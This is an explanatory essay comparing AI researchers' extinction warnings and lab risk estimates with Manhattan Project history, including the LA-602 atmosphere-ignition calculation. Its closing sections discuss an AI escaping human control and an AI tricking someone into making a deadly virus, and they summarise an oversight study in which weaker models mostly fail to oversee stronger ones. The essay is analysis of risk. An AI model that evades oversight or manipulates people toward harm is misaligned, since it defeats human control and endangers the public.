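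In May 2023 Hinton signed the statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed it, according to Nautilus. All three companies kept building more capable models.

Christopher Nolan, the director of the film *Oppenheimer*, made the phrase famous that July. At a panel in New York for the 78th anniversary of the Trinity test, he said that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this as their 'Oppenheimer moment'" and were looking to the story for guidance on their responsibilities. Den of Geek's *We Are Living in an ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ Thanks to AI Development* reports that when the moderator, Chuck Todd, asked whether Silicon Valley was really thinking about this, Nolan could not suppress a chuckle as he answered, "I mean, they say that they do." He was passing on private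 conversations, so it is hard to know how many researchers had used the phrase or what they meant by it.

Nolan's own lesson was about accountability. He expected AI to enter defence systems and eventually control nuclear weapons. He feared that people would then treat the AI as a separate entity, so that whoever programmed or used it would not have to answer for what it did. According to ComingSoon, he thought Oppenheimer's story helps to show where some of the responsibilities lie, though he did not claim it offers easy answers.

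### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that neither company was acting responsibly. Two days later the post had over 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). The magazine's reporter complained that yet another doomsday post had left the public anxious and unsure what to do.

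Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Their researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone. He called for a temporary ban on making models more capable, and asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or demand different conditions, as quoted in The Journal's *Researcher quits leading AI company over fears technology could ‘kill us all’*.

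Several of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him. In a reply to Coxon, Evan Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he called the risk from present models low. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing AI that may be more capable than its overseers, gave no number but wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

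Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that superintelligence will kill everyone at about 50 per cent, mostly because of what people do in the next few years to a decade. He did not expect his estimate to fall below 10 per cent or rise above 90 before the matter was settled. His estimate and Hubinger's are far apart, and both are guesses, but even the lower of the two is a risk few people would accept from any other industry.

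Nautilus wrote that AI scientists seemed to be having "their own Oppenheimer moment". The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* compared the warnings with those of 1945 and 1946, when scientists called for international control of the bomb. *One World or None*, a 1946 collection of essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer and others, became a bestseller. But in October 1945, The Nation's editors had already judged world government unfeasible for the moment, because politicians feared a rival more than a distant catastrophe. The Cold War soon ended hopes of cooperation. AI companies now give much the same reason for not slowing down, and the precedent suggests that alarming the public will not be enough to make them slow down.

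### What did Oppenheimer regret?

Oppenheimer's public unease came after the bombing of Japan. Before it, some colleagues urged him to support a demonstration of the bomb on an uninhabited island, but he sided with the officials who wanted a surprise attack, as his biographer Mark Wolverton recounts in Broad Street Review's *Move over, Dr. Strangelove*. He also helped with the technical planning of how to use the bomb to the most destructive effect.

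The line from the Bhagavad Gita, "Now I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds", is the best-known sign of Oppenheimer's remorse. He is supposed to have thought of it as he watched the Trinity test, but the famous recording of him saying it is from a 1965 television documentary. Physics Today's *Why the fascination with Oppenheimer?* (2023) points out that nobody will ever know whether the words came to him at the time.

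Oppenheimer's statements from the years just after the war are better evidence. Within months of Hiroshima he called the bomb "an evil thing", and in October 1945 he told President Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman called him a crybaby in a later letter. Oppenheimer later wrote that "the physicists have known sin; and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose." Some of the physicists he was speaking for objected, according to PSR Arizona's *What Did Oppenheimer Say After the First Atomic Test?* (2023).

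None of this amounts to saying that he should have refused. In the essay about sin, which Time reported on, he also wrote about the good science would go on to do. Wolverton writes that Oppenheimer always rejected being portrayed as a guilt-ridden scientist, and said until the end of his life that building and using the bomb had been tragic but necessary. He seems to have felt the gravity of what he had done without thinking it was wrong. An AI researcher who takes him as a model could therefore be deeply troubled and still do everything he did.

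The hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel for people who want to stop superintelligence before it exists. In 1949 Oppenheimer tried to prevent a weapon that nobody yet knew how to build, arguing that it would be an instrument of genocide. He failed, and the enemies he made helped drive him out of government in 1954. But he had already dropped his opposition in 1951, when physicists found a more promising design. If AI researchers object to a method partly because it looks unpromising, their objections may also weaken when it starts to work.

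### Scientists who acted before Hiroshima

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that only when the bomb fell on Japan "did we start thinking about the moral implications", but some of the scientists must have started earlier.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944. He worked on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one, and he left that December after learning that the Germans had given up. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his example could not influence them, and the work continued. His influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

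In June 1945, scientists including James Franck, Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg wrote the Franck Report, which proposed showing Japan the bomb's power at an uninhabited place before dropping it on a city. In July, Szilard drafted a petition asking Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender before the bomb was used. Physics Today puts the number of signatures at 70, and Nautilus puts it between 70 and 155.

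Neither the report nor the petition reached Truman's desk. According to Physics Today, they probably would not have mattered if they had, because officials had thought of the bomb as a military weapon from the start and were only waiting for it to be ready. The documents achieved nothing during the war, but they show that some of the scientists had seen an alternative, which makes it harder to excuse the others by saying that nobody thought of one.

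All three efforts came late. Rotblat left seven months before the Trinity test, and the petition dates from the month of the test. Szilard had been much more successful in 1939, when he drafted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. That letter encouraged the government to pursue the bomb, whereas his petition asked it to hold back from using a weapon on which it had spent a fortune. Common Dreams concludes that scientists have considerable influence, and with it "a profound moral and political responsibility". The history supports the claim about responsibility better than the claim about influence, at least for scientists who want to limit something their government wants.

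AI researchers can speak in public, which gives them a large advantage over the physicists. Szilard's petition was secret, while Coxon's post reached millions of people within hours. But one man could have granted Szilard's request, whereas a ban on improving AI would need the agreement of many companies and more than one government. Coxon was unsure that an agreement could be made global.

Rotblat's case also bears on the most common reason for carrying on, the race against a rival. Most of the physicists had joined to build a bomb before Germany did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and although nobody thought Japan could build a bomb before the war ended, the scientists at Los Alamos kept working just as hard, as PSR Arizona notes. By then they had other reasons, including the hope of ending the war.

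According to Coxon, people at Anthropic believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must reach superintelligence first. In February 2026 the company removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks of its models. It argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry. That may well be true, but someone who stays in a race for that reason should be able to say what news about the rivals would justify stopping, and should keep checking for it. Rotblat did this at Los Alamos, but hardly anyone else there seems to have.

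### Are company heads like Oppenheimer?

Vanity Fair's editor raised the Oppenheimer comparison with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in an interview in autumn 2026. Altman replied that he did not want to show "false modesty", but that inventing AI was "a collective effort" by a relatively small number of brilliant scientists and engineers. He was talking about credit for the invention and did not address who would deserve blame.

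Later in the interview, Altman said it would be toxic to go through life thinking of himself as the main character. He then said he would like history books to describe AI as something people were given, like a new fire. The Polish article *Szef OpenAI mówi o sobie jak o zbawcy ludzkości* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that the interviewer suggested the name Prometheus, after the Titan who stole fire for humanity, and that Altman repeated it. The article calls this hubris. The film *Oppenheimer* is based on the biography *American Prometheus*, whose title also alludes to Prometheus's punishment for giving people fire.

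Altman said that OpenAI had held back a version of its Astra 6.1 model because it was too risky. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a 'Bully'* quotes him as saying, "We feel the weight of this." He also worried that a few people who thought of themselves as benevolent dictators would decide what everyone else could have.

In a column published in Mint, Peggy Noonan argues that comparing Altman to Oppenheimer is much too kind to Altman. Oppenheimer was a scientist working for a government that oversaw the whole project, she writes, while Altman is a businessman whom nobody oversees. Oppenheimer's government was also trying to end a war in which an invasion of Japan might have caused millions of casualties, and AI companies have no such reason to hurry. Noonan thinks they are closer to Dr Frankenstein, though she adds that he "wasn't mindlessly competing with the lab next door".

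She exaggerates when she writes that all of AI's inventors and leaders admit it may bring physical disaster, since Yann LeCun has ridiculed the idea. She also scorns Altman's answer to a question about a button that would pause every AI company at once. He said the companies would need "things like antitrust exemptions" before they could discuss it. This does sound evasive, but competitors who agree to hold back a product can get into legal trouble.

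Her main point stands, and it implies that the heads of AI companies are more responsible than Oppenheimer was. He could say that an elected government had decided to build and use the bomb, but Altman can't say that about OpenAI's models. The point applies less to employees such as Coxon and Hubinger, who don't decide what their company does and are more like the scientists who signed the petition.

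The venture-capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, has published an opposing reading of the comparison. Torenberg's *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026) responds to a dispute in which Anthropic resisted giving the American armed forces unrestricted use of its AI. Torenberg imagines that in 1945 a private firm led by Oppenheimer, the McBombalds Corporation, has built the bomb. Truman wants to buy two. Oppenheimer offers him either a demonstration in an uninhabited area or a bomb with a switch that disarms it near cities, while the firm keeps its own arsenal without that limit.

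Torenberg thinks it would be absurd for Oppenheimer and his friends to have more access to the bomb than the government, or to extract concessions in exchange for it. He concludes that the only remaining choice is whom to trust with such weapons, not whether to build them, and that "America is all we have."

Torenberg's thought experiment is a fair challenge to anyone who wants AI companies to act as a moral check on the government. His imaginary Oppenheimer asks for roughly what the Franck Report asked for, but the real scientists could only plead, and most people who admire them would hesitate to give them a veto over an elected president in wartime. Torenberg treats the decision to build as already made because, if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is right about AI, the company already has such a weapon and others may soon have one too. But Coxon was asking for a halt to further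 development, which could still matter even if today's models are already weapons. Torenberg invests in AI, so he has an obvious interest in treating the question of whether to keep building as closed.

Torenberg opens with Truman's retort to Oppenheimer in the film, that the people of Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. Physics Today agrees up to a point. We seldom blame the inventors of firebombs or machine guns, and hold the politicians and generals who ordered their use responsible. This division of blame works if somebody chooses to use AI as a weapon, but not if an AI escapes human control, which is the danger that worries Coxon and Hubinger most. The harm would then not depend on a decision by someone like Truman. The Nation makes the same point about the Cold War, when somebody had to give the order to launch and, on a few important occasions, somebody refused.

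### Does the comparison flatter the people who make it?

A researcher who speaks of an Oppenheimer moment is claiming that their work is as momentous as the atomic bomb and that they are thoughtful enough to be troubled by it. People made similar complaints about Oppenheimer. The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on the bomb, reportedly said that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin.

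The public may be too ready to give scientists moral credit for their doubts. Wolverton thinks that people who don't understand science find the tormented scientist comforting, because the alternative is somebody with the same power and no conscience. Physics Today suggests that we remember the Manhattan Project's physicists partly because they expressed their doubts so eloquently, and warns against being credulous, since those doubts did not change the course of the war. AI researchers could get the same credit for worrying, whatever they then did.

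Critics made a cruder form of the charge to Axios, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were hyping their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Common Dreams reported that Anthropic's founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion by the end of the company's first day on the stock market.

Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He gave up a good deal, though he still had some financial interest in AI because he owned shares in OpenAI. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, though this is easier to say than to do.

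Coxon also claimed that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, the opposite of what one would expect from a marketing campaign. Outsiders can't check this, and Axios concedes that the warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise", but argues that ignoring people who have seen unreleased models would be reckless. The December 2024 survey is better evidence that the fear is not just a sales pitch, since it found similar fears among AI researchers in general.

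Vanity is harder to rule out as a motive than greed, but a vain person's warning can still be correct. The more serious worry is that scientists confess instead of acting. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found Hubinger's reply more shocking than Coxon's resignation, presumably because Hubinger shared Coxon's fear but did not resign.

A safety researcher has a reasonable defence for staying. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would still build its models, and somebody less worried might end up in charge of aligning them. This is a stronger form of Hinton's "normal excuse", because the researcher's job is to reduce the danger. Someone in Coxon's old job, making models more capable, can only say that the harm would happen anyway. That may be true if one researcher leaves, as it was when Rotblat did, but it would not be true if a large share of them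 left together.

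## Does AI have anything like the calculation that the atmosphere would not ignite?

Coxon and Hubinger fear that AI could kill everyone without anybody intending it. Some of the physicists who designed the atomic bomb had a similar fear, that it might ignite the atmosphere, and they dealt with it by calculation, but nobody has managed an equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

### Teller's question

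In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer and a small group of theorists studied whether the heat of a fission bomb could start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which later became the idea behind the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, one of the group, pointed out that the explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth, and that it might also start fusion in the air or the sea. If that reaction kept itself going, a single test would burn up the whole planet. Ord notes that a secret German test could also have done this.

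Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, who was appalled. Compton recalled thinking it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending the human race. Teller also consulted Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The group soon concluded that the danger appeared only because Teller's assumptions were very pessimistic. Teller later gave the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski. In a 1991 interview quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, Bethe said Konopinski had shown that igniting the atmosphere was "incredibly impossible".

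By the time of the Trinity test, the idea had become a joke. Fermi reportedly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico. But when the flash lasted longer than he expected, James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### Why the air does not burn

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report, LA-602, in August 1946. That was 13 months after the Trinity test, though some accounts treat the report as the document that cleared the test. The wartime reasoning was probably similar.

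Air is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei that fuse can release about 17.7 million electronvolts, slightly more than Cockcroft and Walton got from each lithium reaction. But each nucleus contains seven protons, so the two repel each other strongly and rarely fuse unless the air is extremely hot. For the reaction to spread, fusion in one patch of air would have to heat the next patch enough to start fusion there. Each patch would have to gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy.

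The losses come from electrons, which break free of their atoms at these temperatures and take energy from the nuclei. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off radiation. Air is very transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes without heating the air nearby.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists made worst-case assumptions. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that two nuclei fused every time they touched, and that their electrical repulsion made no difference. Every fusion released the full 17.7 million electronvolts, and all that energy stayed where it was released. The physicists also considered the steam that an explosion might raise from the ocean, because its hydrogen could react with nitrogen. They found that this would not make the danger greater than they had already assumed.

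Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The physicists divided the energy lost through radiation by the energy gained from fusion and called the result the "safety factor". It shrinks as the air gets hotter, to about 1.6 just above 10 million electronvolts, which is more than 100 billion degrees. The safety factor works like the inverse of the multiplication factor, k, since the reaction dies out as long as the safety factor stays above 1.

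The margin of 1.6 is safer than it sounds, because it already allows for the worst-case assumptions and no bomb of the time could have heated enough air to that temperature. The report's abstract, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, gives the required volume as more than 1,000 cubic metres. Heating that much air would take the complete fission of about one and a half tonnes of material, even if all the energy went into the air. The physicists thought that at most 1 per cent of it would, which raises the amount to 150 tonnes. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

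A hydrogen bomb could come closer, because it loses less of its energy as radiation. But a large mass of hot air also loses energy when outgoing radiation collides with fast electrons and carries off still more of their energy. So while a larger sphere of uranium sustains a reaction more easily, a large enough fireball in air goes out on its own.

The three physicists allowed for a distant possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, ruled out a self-spreading reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans. They also calculated that a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite the oceans if the water contained twenty times as much deuterium as it does.

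### Three in a million

The popular story that Compton accepted a small chance of destroying the world comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

It is hard to see where the figure of three in a million could have come from. LA-602 gives no probability of ignition, and nobody could derive one from a safety factor of 1.6, which compares two amounts of energy. Bethe thought ignition was impossible. Compton may have meant the most risk he would tolerate, which Buck then mistook for a calculated result. He may also have been putting a number on his doubts about the calculation. Either way, the figure is poor evidence of what the physicists believed in 1945.

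The story raises the question of who should decide what risk is acceptable. Ord credits the physicists with taking Teller's concern seriously, but points out that wartime secrecy prevented outside review. The scientists also had a motive to find the bomb safe, since their country badly wanted it. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, raised a similar objection in a letter to Bethe in 1946, before an underwater test in the Pacific. He wrote that, to an outsider, the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, and his main concern was that the public might turn against science if it learned how flimsy the argument was.

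### Opposite lessons for AI

Peggy Noonan writes in Mint that people who oppose federal regulation of AI compare fears about AI to some physicists' fear that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which it did not. They see both as the sort of "exotic fears" that accompany every breakthrough. She replies that only a few of the physicists held this fear, and that Oppenheimer set it aside after consulting colleagues and reviewing their calculations.

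Her reply points to the main weakness of the argument. Physicists had already found good reasons to reject the fear of igniting the atmosphere before the Trinity test, so the test was not what showed it to be groundless. Physicists later did the same with the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth, partly by pointing out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. These false alarms show that people can sometimes answer a frightening question, but anyone who cites them as a precedent still has to answer the one about AI. And because nobody would be left to record a true alarm about human extinction, a record of false ones is less reassuring than it seems.

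The precedent does give some reason not to treat a frightening possibility as an established danger. Teller was a first-rate physicist, but his fear depended on assumptions that proved wrong on closer examination. Some arguments about superintelligence may have the same fault.

*Newsweek* drew the opposite lesson in a September 2026 article, which Kurir's *TRI ZNAKA UPOZORENJA Veštačka inteligencija je stigla do Openhajmerove dileme* summarises in Serbian. Physicists could gradually set limits on the danger of ignition, first through Bethe's calculations and later through LA-602. Superintelligence has no equivalent of LA-602, only estimates from people who admit they are guessing. According to the article, developers train these systems instead of building them in the usual way, and training can hide problems that become obvious only later.

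*Newsweek* makes the physics sound a little more final than Konopinski and his colleagues did, since they asked for better measurements. But its contrast with AI is fair. The physicists could list the nuclei in the air, knew the forces between them, and could say which way their assumptions erred, while nobody can do any of this for superintelligence.

### Was Chicago Pile-1 safe because Fermi understood it?

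In a related argument on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Fermi's reactor experiment looks reckless by modern standards. General Groves had wanted it held outside Chicago, but construction there was behind schedule. Compton, who was in charge in Chicago, did not ask the university's president for permission because he thought the president would have to refuse. High-school dropouts waiting for their draft notices stacked the bricks. When Conant learned about all this, he reportedly turned white.

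Nothing went wrong with Fermi's pile, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit this to his knowing in advance when it would go critical and how little further he could safely go. "Disaster was avoided by understanding, not by safety theater", they write. Inspectors and a thick safety handbook would not have helped people who did not know why the bricks got warm. They add that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model a chain reaction.

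Rules are of little use to people who do not know what the rules should prevent. Fermi understood the reaction, but he also had control rods and a crew ready to pour cadmium solution over the pile, and he checked his predictions against a neutron counter at every stage. He knew which precautions mattered because he understood the reaction, and those precautions gave him some protection in case he was mistaken.

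Experts can be badly mistaken about systems they understand well. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. By Ord's figures, its designers expected a yield of 5 megatons and got three times as much, more than a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel and thought the lithium-7 would be inert, so they removed much of the lithium-7. But fast neutrons also break up lithium-7, releasing tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The remaining lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

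Ord uses Castle Bravo to question the ignition calculation. The bomb's designers had worked on their problem for longer and knew more about fusion than Teller's group had. He thinks we should have demanded a chance of less than 1 per cent that the ignition calculation contained a major error, and he doubts that it met this standard. In 2010 he and two colleagues gave a general rule for cases like this:

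risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose a calculation shows that a catastrophe is impossible, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is seriously flawed, and a one in a hundred chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk is then one in 100,000, more than three times the limit in Buck's story.

Castle Bravo is not a perfect test of LA-602, however. The bomb's designers were trying to predict the yield as accurately as they could, so one overlooked reaction was enough to ruin the prediction. LA-602 considered the worst case and already assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they touched, so a discovery that nitrogen was more reactive than expected would have done much less damage to its conclusion. A mistake about how heat spreads through air could still have made that conclusion wrong.

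Yudkowsky and Soares bring up Castle Bravo themselves and accept that Fermi might have met a similar surprise. They do not claim that he behaved entirely responsibly. They defend him partly on the grounds that his experiment could have ruined part of Chicago but could not have killed everyone, and that in 1942 nobody knew how far the Germans had got. The level of understanding an experiment requires therefore depends on how much harm it could do. If superintelligence could cause human extinction, its developers would need to understand it better than Fermi understood his pile, and at present they understand it far less well.

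### What could play this part for AI?

In 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, called on AI companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence, which he named the Compton constant. He said it was not enough for companies to feel good about their systems, and hoped that an agreed figure would create the political will for international safety rules. *The Guardian*'s report on the proposal gave Compton's odds as one in three million instead of three in a million, nine times too low.

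Tegmark and three colleagues had made a first attempt that year, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They had weaker language models try to oversee stronger opponents in four games. In one, the overseer looked for a flaw that the other model had planted in computer code. The researchers used the results to estimate how overseers would do as the gap in ability widened, then calculated the odds for a chain of overseers in which each model, once checked, helps to check a slightly stronger one. If the final AI was 400 Elo points above the first overseer, enough for a chess player to score about ten points out of eleven, oversight succeeded 52 per cent of the time in a debating game and between 9 and 14 per cent of the time in the other three. Tegmark put the Compton constant at about 90 per cent.

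Other researchers can repeat the games, so this figure is easier to examine than a personal estimate. But the chance of failure ranges from about 48 to 91 per cent depending on the game, and nobody knows which game, if any, resembles the control of a superintelligence. It is also unclear whether the assumptions overstate or understate the danger, whereas LA-602 was convincing largely because its assumptions all overstated it.

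A closer counterpart to LA-602 would show that AI cannot sustain its own improvement even on the worst plausible assumptions. That would require an upper limit on k that is below 1. The estimates by Cunningham and colleagues run from about 0.2 to 1.2, so the available evidence can't establish such a limit. Even a firm limit would rule out only a self-sustaining explosion, and AI could still become dangerous through years of ordinary research by people.

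Another possibility is a mathematical proof that a particular AI will stay under human control, which is roughly what Russell hopes for. Computers can now check very long proofs, but they can't check whether the definitions in a proof describe the real world. Castle Bravo's designers made this kind of mistake when they left out the lithium-7, and checking their sums would not have revealed it.

The hardest part of such a calculation for AI would probably be covering every route to extinction. Air contains only a few kinds of nucleus, so the physicists could check the possible reactions one by one. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports a dispute about one route, in which an AI tricks somebody into making a deadly virus. Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, finds this very easy to imagine. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has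 a doctorate in microbiology, thinks the work is so delicate that it would probably fail. Experiments could help settle that dispute, but ruling out one route would leave others, and a superintelligence, unlike the air, might search for and find routes that nobody had listed.

For now, the public has only experts' probabilities, such as Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent and Irving's of about 50. Nobody can look up the inputs to these figures and correct one, the way physicists could have corrected LA-602 by measuring how nitrogen reacts. The estimates also may not be independent. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), but he said this after Hubinger had given that number.

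Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof, or they come to resemble religious arguments. This is a good reason not to treat the estimates as measurements, but a weaker reason to ignore them. Nobody could safely have tested the claim that the atmosphere would not ignite either, though physicists could test its premises one at a time. Khlaaf's standard also applies to people who say the risk from AI is negligible, since they have no calculation to support that claim.

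Even without a calculation, AI companies could improve how they judge the risk. Ord suggests that the Manhattan Project, even under wartime secrecy, could have had one team look for the strongest case against going ahead and another work on the problem independently, to see whether it reached the same answer for the same reasons. AI companies could do both and, unlike the physicists, could also let outsiders check the work. *Newsweek*'s article suggests watching whether the companies' own risk estimates change and, if they do, what public evidence the companies give for the change.
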